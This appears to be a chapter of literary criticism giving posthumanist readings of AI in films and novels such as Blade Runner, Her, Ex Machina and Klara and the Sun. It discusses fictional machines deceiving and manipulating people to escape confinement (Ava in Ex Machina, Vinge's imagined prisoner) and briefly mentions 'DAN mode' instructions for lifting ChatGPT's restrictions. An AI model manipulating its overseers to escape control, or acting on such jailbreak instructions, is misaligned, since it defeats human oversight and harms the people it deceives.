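Critical posthumanists tend to leave forecasts like Kurzweil's alone, as *Posthumanist Subjectivities* observes. Many of them study stories instead. Herbrechter and Callus (2011), in *What Is a Posthumanist Reading?*, propose reading a text for its assumptions about "what it means to be human". For a story about an intelligent machine, the ideas above lead to five questions:

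- What body does it have? Following Hayles, a critic looks for whatever keeps the machine running and lets it sense the world. If it appears only as a calm voice, the story may be treating it as pure mind and leaving out the power station.
- Whose work does it do? The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Haraway would also ask who built the machine and who used to do its job.
- What gender or race does the story give it, and why? Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines begins with a game in which a judge tries to tell a man from a woman by their typed answers. Most people remember only the later version with a computer, but Hayles thinks the two belong together.
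- Where is the line between machines and people, and who guards it? A story may include a test for telling them apart. A critic would ask who designed the test, and what happens to a person who fails it.
- Who counts as human? Wolfe would ask whether the machine has to resemble us before anyone cares about it. Ferrando warns that some thinkers welcome robots and aliens while ignoring differences among people, so a critic should also look at how the story treats its human servants, foreigners and women.

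Herbrechter warns that a story may question the line between people and machines and then restore it at the end, when the hero turns out to be human and the machine dies. He therefore doubts that science fiction changes many minds.

Hayles uses novels to test transhumanist ideas, because a novelist has to imagine the families, laws and jealousies that a manifesto can leave out. Blackford accepts that this is useful, but points out that writers need danger and suspense, which gives them a reason to make any new technology go wrong. A story in which uploading drives people to despair is a good reason to consider that possibility, but not evidence of how likely it is.

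### Reading one story closely or three hundred together

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, took a broader approach in "Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" (2019). They surveyed some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity in the process |
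| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: machines satisfy every desire | Alienation: people stop needing one another |
| Dominance: machines give their owners power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

Cave and Dihal think control decides which side of each pair of hope and fear people get. A machine that does all the work offers ease as long as people can still give it orders. Hayles and Moravec's disagreement fits the first pair, since Moravec hopes for immortality and Hayles fears that whatever wakes up in the computer will no longer be human.

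Unlike a reading of a single novel, the survey can show that a theme runs through many works. It also makes it harder for a critic to pick only the stories that suit a theory. But a category can hide differences between the people in a story. Suppose a factory owner buys robots to break a strike. The owner gains dominance, the strikers face obsolescence, and the customers enjoy a little more ease. Someone sorting the story into one of the four pairs would have to choose one group's point of view, whereas a close reader would start by asking why the story follows the owner and names none of the strikers.

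Close reading has the opposite weakness, because a critic who looks for a hidden servant will probably find one, and another critic may find something else on the same page. A sensible check is to ask whether anything in the story counts against the reading. Surveys are easier to check because two people can sort the same works separately and see how often they agree.

The four pairs cover only part of what singularity writers predict. All four are about control, so they fit the idea that people might stop directing events, but none is about the speed of change. A story can show a robot rebellion in a single scene, while a century of inventions arriving in ten years is much harder to show.

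## Posthumanist readings of machines in film

Film-makers also find the speed of change hard to show. Of four films that critics have given posthumanist readings, only *Her* (2013) has machines that improve so fast that they leave people behind. *Blade Runner* (1982), *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) and *Ex Machina* (2014) are mostly about who counts as a person and who decides.

### Memory and empathy in *Blade Runner*

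Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* takes place in Los Angeles in 2019. The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants, artificial people who work as slaves on other planets, and designs them to die after four years so that they won't develop emotions. The law bans replicants from Earth. When a group comes anyway, Rick Deckard has to hunt them down. To tell replicants from people, he uses the Voight-Kampff test, in which an examiner asks upsetting questions while a machine monitors the subject's eyes for signs of empathy.

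Bertek (2014), in *The Authenticity of the Replica*, argues that the people in *Blade Runner* define themselves by excluding replicants, and that Ridley Scott undermines the distinction. When Deckard tests Rachael and finds that she is a replicant, he immediately starts calling her "it". She later asks whether he has ever taken the test himself, and he doesn't answer. At the end, Roy, the replicants' leader, saves Deckard from a fatal fall moments before dying himself. Roy shows more sympathy than the man hunting him, although replicants are considered inferior because they supposedly lack it.

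The test is also flawed because nobody can ever pass it, as Lovins (2019) concludes in *A Ghost in the Replicant?*, following the geographers Marcus Doel and David Clarke. They reason that no number of good answers proves that someone is human. Deckard usually needs 20 or 30 questions, but he asks Rachael more than a hundred and stops only when he has decided that she is a replicant. Such a test would catch real people too. If each question had a 1% chance of making a person look like a replicant, and one bad answer were enough, about a quarter of people would fail after 30 questions and almost two-thirds after 100.

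Lovins thinks memory matters as much as empathy. In the opening scene of *Blade Runner*, a replicant called Leon gets upset when the examiner accuses him of not helping a dying tortoise. The examiner then asks about his mother, and Leon attacks him. Lovins concludes that Leon failed because he had no memories of a mother, not because he lacked empathy. The scene doesn't quite support that conclusion, since the machine measured Leon's eye responses rather than the content of his answers, and his outburst about the tortoise could have come from fear of discovery.

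Tyrell implanted somebody else's childhood memories in Rachael to make her easier to control. Bertek argues that these memories can still be the basis of a real identity. For example, Rachael can play the piano, even if somebody else took the lessons. Kanjing He (2023) takes a darker view in *Photography, Film and Storytelling of Posthuman Crises in Blade Runner*, in which implanting memories cuts the link between memory and identity. The article also describes the replicants as performing emotions that they may not feel.

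The film partly supports this caution. Pris, another replicant, shakes as if afraid when she meets a designer named Sebastian, but she may be acting, since Roy later uses her friendship with him to get to Tyrell. Leon, however, is visibly upset when Deckard kills Zhora, another of the group, and he gains nothing by showing it. Viewers have no better evidence of what Deckard feels, and he shows much less emotion.

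Some critics go further and say there is no real difference between people and replicants. Bertek quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, for whom "man is a replicant who does not know it". Nobody chooses the experiences that form them, but a company chose Rachael's memories to control her and set the date of Roy's death. If everyone is a replicant, it becomes harder to say what Tyrell did wrong, and Bertek's own point about slavery gets weaker.

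The evidence that Deckard is a replicant depends on the version of Blade Runner. In the 1992 and 2007 versions, he dreams of a unicorn, and a colleague later leaves a paper unicorn outside his flat, as if he knew what was in Deckard's memory. The 1982 release lacks the dream. Scott has said that Deckard is a replicant, but Lovins prefers to leave the matter open. If Deckard is certainly a machine, the film loses the irony of a born human who is colder than the machines he kills.

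In *Blade Runner*, Deckard finds only one of the four replicants by detection. Posthumanist readings explain why Scott spends so much time on interviews and family photographs better than calling the film a detective story does.

### The merger in *Ghost in the Shell*

Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* follows Major Motoko Kusanagi, a government agent in 2029 whose only living part is her brain. Her employer, Section Nine, owns her artificial body and would take it back, with the memories it holds, if she resigned. She hunts a hacker known as the Puppet Master, which turns out to be a program that a rival agency wrote for espionage and that became conscious.

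The Puppet Master can copy itself, but it wants true offspring, so it asks Kusanagi to merge with it. Just after they merge, the rival agency's snipers destroy her body. Her partner, Batou, saves her brain case and puts it into a young girl's artificial body. The being that wakes up there is neither Kusanagi nor the Puppet Master, and it leaves to explore the network.

*Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell* (Silvio, 1999) gives two opposite readings of these events. In the first, Kusanagi is the kind of cyborg Haraway hoped for. She is stronger than her male colleague Togusa, who is almost entirely human, and she makes the decisions. At first her body is a kind of prison, since her employer owns it. The merger frees her, because Batou buys the new body on the black market and Section Nine has no claim to it.

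In the second reading, Oshii undercuts much of this. Kusanagi's camouflage is built into her skin, so she undresses before she fights. Male characters wear theirs as clothing and never appear naked. The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that she "will bear my offspring onto the net itself", and controls her body while they merge. Silvio sees in this the ancient pairing of a male mind with a female body that exists to have children.

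The point about clothing is hard to answer, and a plot summary would miss it. The point about motherhood is weaker, since Silvio admits that Kusanagi doesn't give birth to anyone because both parents turn into the child. The reading also relies on the wording of the English translation, which is fair for a study of American audiences but is weaker evidence of Oshii's intentions. In the scene, the Puppet Master is using a female body, so the image doesn't match the translated dialogue.

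Lovins reads the same ending as a triumph. Kusanagi dives in the sea, although her heavy body would sink if its floats failed, because she wants to feel something, even fear or loneliness. Lovins therefore treats the merger as the ultimate act of empathy, in which nothing separates one being from another. This seems a stretch, because empathy means feeling for somebody else, and once two minds have become one, there is nobody else to feel for.

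After the merger, the new being still has Kusanagi's brain and an artificial body. According to Lovins, only the film's last line, about how vast the network is, hints that it might soon need neither. (In the 2004 sequel it has no body of its own.) The Puppet Master, however, had a mind before it had any living part, though Batou had believed that only organic brains could have one. Oshii's characters can therefore be persons without flesh, but they still need hardware, since a network consists of computers and cables. Hayles's objection to the idea of free-floating information would apply to the new being wherever it went.

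Critics also disagree about how far the new being is two minds. *Contested Utopias* complains that Oshii hints at a collective mind and then falls back on individualism. The last scene supports this, since the new being speaks as one person, turns down Batou's offer of a home and leaves alone. *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness* stresses instead that Oshii preserves a little individual agency within networked minds. That agency may matter to someone whose employer used to own her memories. Tong, in *Dis/Corporatization*, likewise sees Kusanagi's artificial body as letting others treat her life as an object to control and trade.

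### A singularity seen from outside in *Her*

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, a lonely man called Theodore buys an operating system with a personality. It names itself Samantha, talks to him through an earpiece, and falls in love with him. Over the next few months she gets steadily more intelligent. She and other operating systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter. Soon afterwards they all leave, and Theodore never finds out where they went.

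Two posthumanist critics draw opposite conclusions from Samantha's lack of a body. In a 2017 essay, Paula Murphy of Dublin City University argues that the film shows how much even a digital mind depends on matter. Samantha can see the city only because Theodore has put a safety pin through his shirt pocket to hold up the camera. When a volunteer named Isabella acts as her sexual surrogate, the evening goes badly. Once Samantha no longer runs on matter, she and Theodore can't stay together.

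Phelan (2023), in *Images of Potential and Capture*, thinks the lack of a body sets Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her*, free. Film-makers usually turn female machines into things to look at, but nobody can look at her. Phelan notices that when Theodore switches her on, Jonze cuts between his face and the computer screen, but after she chooses her name, the camera stays on Theodore and she stops being a product on a desk. At first she longs for a human body, but later she says she is glad not to have one, because she can be in many places at once and won't die.

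Phelan admits that most viewers can easily picture Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha. In one scene, Theodore describes touching a body he has made up. So although the camera never shows Samantha, viewers and Theodore can still imagine a body for her.

Murphy's reading explains small details, such as the safety pin. It is less convincing about the break-up, which may have more to do with speed. Samantha tells Theodore that their relationship is like a book she loves, but the words have drifted almost infinitely far apart. She also admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time. If she does this by switching between them, she must think about 8,316 times as fast as a person, and a one-second pause would feel to her like two hours and nineteen minutes. She could therefore find Theodore unbearably slow whether or not she ran on matter.

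Samantha is also in love with 641 of the 8,316, and Theodore feels betrayed. Phelan reads this as a sign that she has moved beyond ownership into many unranked relationships. That helps explain why "unfaithful" is not quite the right word for her, since loving someone else need not take any of her time from Theodore. But she tells him only when he asks. People can reasonably expect honesty from any kind of mind, and the theory gives no reason to excuse her silence.

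The ending is unusual because the audience stays with the people. As Murphy points out, Jonze shows only Theodore's view, not Samantha's. This is close to Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which people can't follow events. The singularity is also very mild. The city looks the same afterwards, and Theodore writes a kind letter to his former wife. In Chalmers's terms, the outcome is isolation, in which people survive but lose contact with the machines.

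Writers have filled in the missing part of the story very differently:

- The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction sees the machines as kindly preparing people for a world they will no longer understand. By the end, the human characters get on better with one another and are more content.
- Coyne (2014), in *The singularity paradox*, thinks the systems lured lonely people into an "empathy trap", fed on their experience and merged into a mind that takes over the universe. He admits that this is how he chooses to read the film. Nothing on screen shows a takeover, and no character finds Samantha frightening.
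- Kurzweil objects in a review that she improves too fast. On his figures a human-level AI would roughly double in ability each year, and the story seems to last a year at most, so she should end up about twice as capable as she began. He also thinks her departure makes little sense, which is not surprising from someone who expects people to merge with their machines and keep up.

Other critics doubt that *Her* is really about machines. Flisfeder and Burnham (2017), in *Love and Sex in the Age of Capitalist Realism*, use psychoanalysis to connect the characters' failures in love with failures at work. The philosopher Troy Jollimore, whom Murphy cites, thinks Jonze is attacking the dream of having something like love without dealing with other people. Jagoe, in *Depersonalized Intimacy*, complains that Jonze settles for a standard romantic plot and wastes the chance to imagine a different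 kind of closeness. That complaint is fair for most of the film, but the ending is unusual for a romance, because the couple part when one partner loves 641 others and is giving up matter.

Part of the story of Jonze's *Her* has come true since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* (2024) separates Jonze's idea of a machine with a human-like voice, consciousness and personality from his idea of a romance between a person and such a machine. It then discusses a Chinese blogger who calls herself Midnight Howling Husky and writes about her romance with ChatGPT. She uses "DAN mode", a set of instructions meant to make the chatbot ignore its usual restrictions.

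Her case weakens readings of Theodore's romance as a far-future fantasy. It also shows that the second thing Jonze imagined can happen before the first, because people can fall in love with a machine before anybody knows whether it feels anything. Jollimore asked whether Samantha has feelings or only simulates them, and users of real products now face the same question.

Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her*, is a single mind that holds 8,316 conversations at once and knows about all 641 of her lovers. ChatGPT is a poor guide to those loves. It holds far more conversations at once, but in separate runs of the same model, and the run talking to one user has no access to the others. The relationships also end differently. Samantha leaves, and Jonze never shows the company that sold her trying to keep her, whereas a chatbot's user is more likely to lose a companion because the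 company changes or withdraws it.

### Ava's escape in *Ex Machina*

In Alex Garland's film a young programmer, Caleb, visits the remote home of his employer, Nathan, who has built a robot called Ava. She has a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and lives behind glass. Nathan asks Caleb to interview her and judge whether she is conscious. In Turing's game the judge can't see the machine, but Caleb knows from the start what Ava is. He eventually learns that the real test is whether she can manipulate him into helping her escape.

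Caleb reprograms the locks, and Ava and another robot, Kyoko, stab Nathan to death, though Kyoko dies too. Ava then covers herself with skin from Nathan's other robots, locks Caleb in and walks out.

Phelan reports a favourable reading by Ana Oancea, who thinks Ava succeeds because she understands her audience. In one scene she puts on a flowered dress, kneels in front of Caleb and tells him this is what she would wear on their date. Caleb and many viewers see an innocent girl who needs rescuing. Phelan agrees that Garland uses the stereotype to expose it. When Ava leaves, Caleb becomes the one nobody listens to, as he pounds on the glass and screams but the soundproof walls and the music drown him out.

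However, Phelan thinks Ava escapes only physically. She stops being a victim and becomes a villain, another old role for women. Garland films her struggle with Nathan somewhat like a sexual assault, with Ava on top. Her new body is made of parts Nathan designed to his own taste. Sunny Hawkins, whom Phelan also cites, points out that Ava takes her skin from a robot that looks Asian, so she gains her freedom by using another body as raw material. On this view, Ava remains within the categories of man, woman and machine that Samantha escapes.

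Hawkins's observation is valuable because a summary would mention only that Ava disguises herself. It also meets one of Ferrando's tests for critics, which is to watch how a story about a new kind of being treats long-marginalized people. But Phelan expects a lot from an escaping prisoner. Ava needs to pass for human as soon as she leaves, and the only skin in the house is the kind Nathan made. If she had left in a form that nobody could classify, somebody would probably have caught her within the hour.

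Phelan also says that Ava manipulates Kyoko for her own ends. The audience can't hear what Ava says to Kyoko, so this is a guess. Nathan uses Kyoko as a servant, so she had her own reasons to pick up a knife.

Other critics also find both rebellion and stereotype in the film. Jones, in *Bluebeardean Futures in Alex Garland's Ex Machina (2015)*, compares it to the tale of Bluebeard, whose wife discovers the bodies of his earlier wives in a locked room. Nathan, too, keeps his earlier robots in cupboards. Jones sees the film as an attack on men who use technology to control women, but finds a dread of female sexuality in Ava's escape. *Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* (2024) similarly argues that female AIs on screen both serve male fantasies and subvert male power. Chaudhary (2024), in *Rewriting Femborgian Narratives*, puts more weight on the subversion and treats both Ava and Samantha as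 female cyborgs who break the rules.

More recent work has shifted some attention from Ava's sex to her body in general. İçöz Ekşi (2026), in *The Future of the Body in Posthuman Cinema*, uses her to examine what happens to human-centred ideas of identity and freedom. The article's subtitle calls such characters human-machine hybrids. The label may fit Ava even though she has no human tissue, because Nathan built her mind from the records of his search engine. It is easier to see her as partly made of people now that developers have trained chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing.

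Whether Ava is a new kind of subject or an old kind of dangerous woman depends partly on what the viewer thinks she owed Caleb. He risked a great deal to free her, so leaving him locked in looks cruel. But he had come to judge whether she was a person, and had spent days enjoying the thought that she might love him.

Ava's sex matters more to how she escapes than to why. Vinge's imaginary prisoner, which talks its way out of a locked house, has no face or sex, yet it would have the same reason to leave and no more reason to take Caleb along. But Caleb would probably have been more careful with a faceless machine. He thinks he is rescuing a woman, so he never seriously asks what she will do once the door is open.

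## Posthumanist readings of machines in novels

In the film *Her*, Spike Jonze can keep the camera on Theodore when the AI Samantha leaves, but readers expect a novelist to go inside the characters' heads. Vernor Vinge, a novelist himself, saw that this would be a problem. He wrote in 1993 that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to respect real science, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead and invented freely, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they couldn't describe. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that writing realistically about such futures is very hard, since neither he nor his audience is posthuman.

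### Writing about a mind better than the writer's

A novelist can easily fake a human mind that runs faster. If the novelist spends an hour on a reply that a character gives in three seconds, the character seems to think 1,200 times as fast as the novelist. But a novelist can't fake a mind with better ideas than anyone has ever had, because the novelist would have to have those ideas first.

The novelist Greg Egan doubts that any mind is beyond human understanding. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that people have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He compares this to how a computer that can do a few basic operations can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If minds work like that, a patient person could eventually follow a superintelligence.

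Egan could be right in principle, but someone with enough paper could carry out every step of a program by hand and still not understand what it was for. A person would also need 114 years to work through one hour's thought by a mind a million times faster, so a reader with limited time would still face Vinge's wall.

Vinge (2013) admits in *Technological Singularity*, an annotated reprint of his 1993 essay, that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines at a safe distance from their plots. The simplest is a great disaster, such as the nuclear war he had suggested in *Omni*. Three novels use more interesting tricks.

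In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters miss the singularity because they are inside stasis fields, where no time passes. They wake to find that everyone else has left for some unknown realm, as The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) describes. They argue about what happened, and Vinge never settles the question. But he does show technological change accelerating. The survivors entered stasis at different dates, and those who went in last own machines far beyond anything the others have.

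In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vernor Vinge changes the laws of physics. The galaxy has Zones, and in Earth's Zone no ship can outrun light and no machine can become superhuman. Both are possible further from the centre, and godlike minds live at the outer edge. Vinge called this a "very tunable restriction on progress". In the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, the characters don't know about the Zones. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* points out that the reader knows what they will never discover, and that at the end they choose the wrong direction to travel. Since nobody thinks physics works like this, the Zones are no reason to expect people to stay in charge. They show how much Vinge felt he had to change to write about human-scale heroes in space.

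In *Accelerando* (2005), Charles Stross follows the inventor Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan through the singularity. Stross assembled the novel from stories published between 2001 and 2004, according to HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)*. He keeps the scenes small, with many family quarrels, and covers the wider history in bulletins that report on the solar system decade by decade. The one superhuman mind in the family scenes inhabits a robot cat, whose small, furry body leads people to underestimate it.

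The literary scholar Joshua Raulerson has written the fullest study of such books. Raulerson's thesis, *Singularities* (2010), calls Vinge's wall an existential challenge to science fiction, because the genre has always worked by extending the present into the future. The book that followed, also titled *Singularities* (2013), treats the singularity as a metaphor that gives shape to the hopes and fears of an anxious period. It also argues that these novels and supposedly factual writing about technology influence each other.

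### Companies that nobody can follow in *Accelerando*

Early in *Accelerando*, Manfred gives his inventions away and expects scarcity to end within a decade. He designs a network of companies that run without staff. By the 2070s, resource-allocation programs called Economics 2.0 have made capitalism obsolete, and machines are taking apart the inner planets to build computers.

In Stross's *Accelerando*, at a party on a floating city above Saturn, Sirhan explains what happened to the people who uploaded themselves and expected a boom. They could copy themselves and run faster, but they were still human, and the price of their labour kept falling. Retraining didn't help because, as Sirhan says, "You can't retrain as a seagull". To take full part in Economics 2.0, they would have to add software that breaks their "narrative chain of consciousness" and leaves only a log of bids and requests.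 Soon afterwards, bailiffs that are themselves limited liability companies arrive by spacecraft to seize the family's memories.

Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, considers Economics 2.0 a dystopia because an economy exists to meet people's needs, which go well beyond food and shelter. Marszalski borrows a list from Bostrom that includes humour, love, dancing and friendship, and concludes that joining Economics 2.0 would be suicidal from the traditional human point of view. The article doesn't deny that new technology makes people richer at first. In one of the earlier bulletins, Bangladesh is a generation away from overtaking Japan.

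A posthumanist reading starts with the hardware. Raulerson's thesis discusses *Accelerando* in a chapter on "the new materiality", and much in the novel fits that heading. Amber and her friends cross space as software inside a gemstone the size of a drinks can, but they still depend on matter as much as people with bodies do, and on whoever owns it. When they come home, nobody will give them the power for their propulsion on credit, and they can exchange only slow text messages with the people they are approaching.

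Critics of this school would also ask why human pleasures should be the standard. By the 2070s, Stross's solar system has about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species, including upgraded animals that demand equal rights, and some of them presumably enjoy things not on Bostrom's list. This is a fair complaint about the list, but it doesn't defend Economics 2.0, whose traders enjoy nothing if Sirhan is right that they have no consciousness left.

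Marszalski takes the speech as Stross's own view, but Sirhan may not be a reliable witness. He is about to ask the family to back a new business, an archive where people can store copies of themselves and try out different lives, so he has a reason to predict disaster. Amber has no such motive, and her account is even bleaker. Beyond the solar system she has seen the remains of civilisations whose own economic systems consumed the minds that created them. Marszalski's reading therefore still holds, though it would be stronger if it rested on Amber's account.

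Sirhan's grandmother Pamela recalls that enthusiasts used to call the new beings "mind children", Moravec's phrase, but she thinks "Vile Offspring" fits them better. Moravec hoped for a graceful handover, and Stross uses Pamela, who remembers how it happened, to answer him.

In an essay comparing the novel with today's AI, Ray Uzwyshyn is more struck by Manfred, who has AI agents negotiating every interaction and no longer owns even his own attention. That part of the book now looks fairly ordinary. The bailiffs are still fantasy, because today's companies need people.

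### People who never had bodies in *Diaspora*

Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins with the birth of Yatima, a character with no parents, in a city made of software. A non-conscious program starts from a "mind seed", a set of instructions derived from human DNA nine centuries earlier. Fifteen million small subprograms then interact to form a unique mind, in a process that Literary Hub's *In Praise of the Info Dump* calls "birth by algorithm".

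*Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), a chapter published separately, follows a new mind, Yatima, as it first learns to tell one thing from another. Yatima then meets other citizens and tries to work out what they are thinking, including what they think about it. It forms the idea of "I" only after that. The chapter suits critics such as Hayles very well, because Yatima's self comes out of dealings with other people. It is also a clever answer to Vinge, because readers can follow Yatima's mind after watching Egan build it.

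*Funk Not Punk* (Vint, 2007) reviews a book in which the critic Thomas Foster gives Greg Egan's *Diaspora* a hopeful posthumanist reading. Foster thinks that when novelists treat people and machines as alike, whatever seems "hardwired" in a person becomes something the person could rewrite. Societies have often denied women and non-white people full standing as citizens because of their bodies, so he sees a world where nobody has to keep the body they started with as more than an escapist dream. Most of the citizens in *Diaspora* have no gender, and Egan refers to them as "ve" instead of "he" or "she".

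A critic writing for The New Atlantis pays more attention to how these citizens behave. Some of them despise minds that live in bodies and call them "bacteria with spaceships". Citizens can take on a distinctly male or female form, but doing so is one of the few things that cause widespread revulsion. This is awkward for Foster, because people who could rewrite anything about themselves have kept a taboo about bodies and only reversed it. Vint has a related doubt about other parts of Foster's book, where the examples often seem more conservative than the conclusions he draws from them.

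In Egan's *Diaspora*, after a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars ravages the Earth, Yatima's friend Inoshiro helps to upload a man named Orlando. Microscopic machines eat through his body as they read it, leaving "a moist pink residue" on the rubble. Inoshiro then picks up a crystal sphere that contains a snapshot of everything Orlando had been. *Self and Skin*, a chapter of Raulerson's 2013 book, compares this scene with Hayles's horrified account of Moravec's robot surgeon and finds Egan's version even more gruesome. The thesis describes the novel as part of a "critique of uploading".

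That description fits the scene better than it fits what follows. Orlando wakes up in the software city, has a son called Paolo, and remains an important character. Egan treats him as the same man throughout. The scene is horrifying to someone watching from outside, but so is surgery. But a novelist can make Orlando survive by writing that he did, so his survival doesn't refute Hayles.

At the end of Egan's *Diaspora*, Paolo decides he has done enough and chooses to die. Yatima considers dying too, but still has mathematics to explore. Vinge worried that an immortal mind must grow or repeat itself, and Egan gives the two friends different but reasonable responses to that worry.

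### Copying Josie in *Klara and the Sun*

Kazuo Ishiguro avoids Vinge's wall by choosing a machine that understands less than the reader. The narrator of *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot bought as a companion for Josie, a sick teenager. Klara is very observant, but she believes the Sun is a kindly being who might cure Josie if asked properly.

Josie's mother takes her to sit for a portrait by Mr Capaldi, who is actually building a physical copy of Josie for Klara to "inhabit" if the girl dies (Mind Matters, 2023). Capaldi insists that there is nothing inside Josie that Klara could not continue. Josie's father is less sure, and asks Klara whether she believes in the human heart. Evans's essay *What does it mean to be human?* (2025–26) treats this as the novel's central question. The father compares the heart to a house with rooms inside rooms, and Klara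 answers that she could learn them all in time.

Milone, in *Humans, Androids, Gods*, reads *Klara and the Sun* as a challenge to the idea that humans are unique, and thinks the machine narrator is a large part of that challenge. The scene at the waterfall supports this reading especially well. The mother asks Klara to imitate her daughter, Josie, and for a few minutes talks to Klara as if she were Josie.

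Shang (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that Ishiguro shows human minds to be irreplaceable and that no machine could replicate one. The last chapter partly supports this, because Klara has come to think the copy of Josie would have failed. She tells her old shop manager that what made Josie special was in the people who loved her rather than in Josie herself. Her reason fits Shang's conclusion but undermines the usual argument for it, that a person has an inner core that can't be copied. Hayles, who thinks a mind extends across people and things, could agree with Klara.

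Ungureanu and Maleeva (2025), in *Bioengineering, AI Spirituality, and Environmental Crisis*, find an unresolved tension between humanist concerns and posthumanist possibilities in Ishiguro's novel. They call the novel a "ustopia", Margaret Atwood's word for a mixture of utopia and dystopia. This seems the best description of the three. Raulerson found a similar mixture of hope and dread in novels about the singularity. Ishiguro's book has no singularity, so the mixture may have more to do with machines that could take a person's place than with how fast technology is moving.

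Josie gets better, so nobody tries out the copy. Even if the copy had failed, that would have revealed little about uploading. Klara learned about Josie by watching her, without scanning her brain, so she would have produced a simulation rather than an emulation.

Other critics focus more on what the plan would have done to Klara. When she asks what would happen to her own body, the mother replies that it is "just fabric". Banerjee's *Just Fabric* compares the position of Artificial Friends to that of slaves, whose bodies plantation owners used as raw material. The comparison fits this scene well, since the mother can't bear to lose her child but gives no thought to Klara's body. It fits Klara's character less well. Enslaved people wanted to be free, and their owners used violence to hold them, whereas Klara ends up in a scrapyard and doesn't complain. Her makers may have built her not to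 mind, which is a different wrong from slavery, if it is a wrong at all.

### What a novel can add to the argument

A novel can change what readers think a forecast would mean if it came true. Chalmers hopes that people will integrate with superintelligent machines, which sounds much better than being left behind. Sirhan's speech raises the question of how much of a person would remain after each upgrade. Anyone who favours integration should be able to answer that question, even if Economics 2.0 never exists.

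Novels can also make an unfamiliar choice easier to judge. It is hard to say in general whether a copy of a dead child would be a comfort, but easier to say whether Josie's mother is doing something terrible, because Ishiguro has shown how she talks to Klara at the waterfall.

Good fiction can mislead readers about how likely its future is, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Suppose the future in *Accelerando* requires ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all ten is about 11%, but a reader who has just finished the book may well feel that it is higher.

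Agreement between novelists and forecasters is also weak evidence. Vinge, who was both, used Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" as his example of a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours. Stross took "mind children" from Moravec. If Raulerson is right that the two kinds of writing shape each other, a forecast and a novel that agree may not be independent.

Fiction is weakest as evidence about whether machines could be conscious. Leblond (2024), in *Posthuman Encounters and Patterns of Care in Klara and the Sun*, finds sharing Klara's point of view exhilarating and thinks stories let us theorise about the inner lives of others, "human and not". They do, but Klara has an inner life because Ishiguro wrote one for her. Readers assume that anyone who says "I" in a novel has thoughts and feelings. People may make the same assumption about a chatbot, which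 would write "I" whether or not it felt anything.
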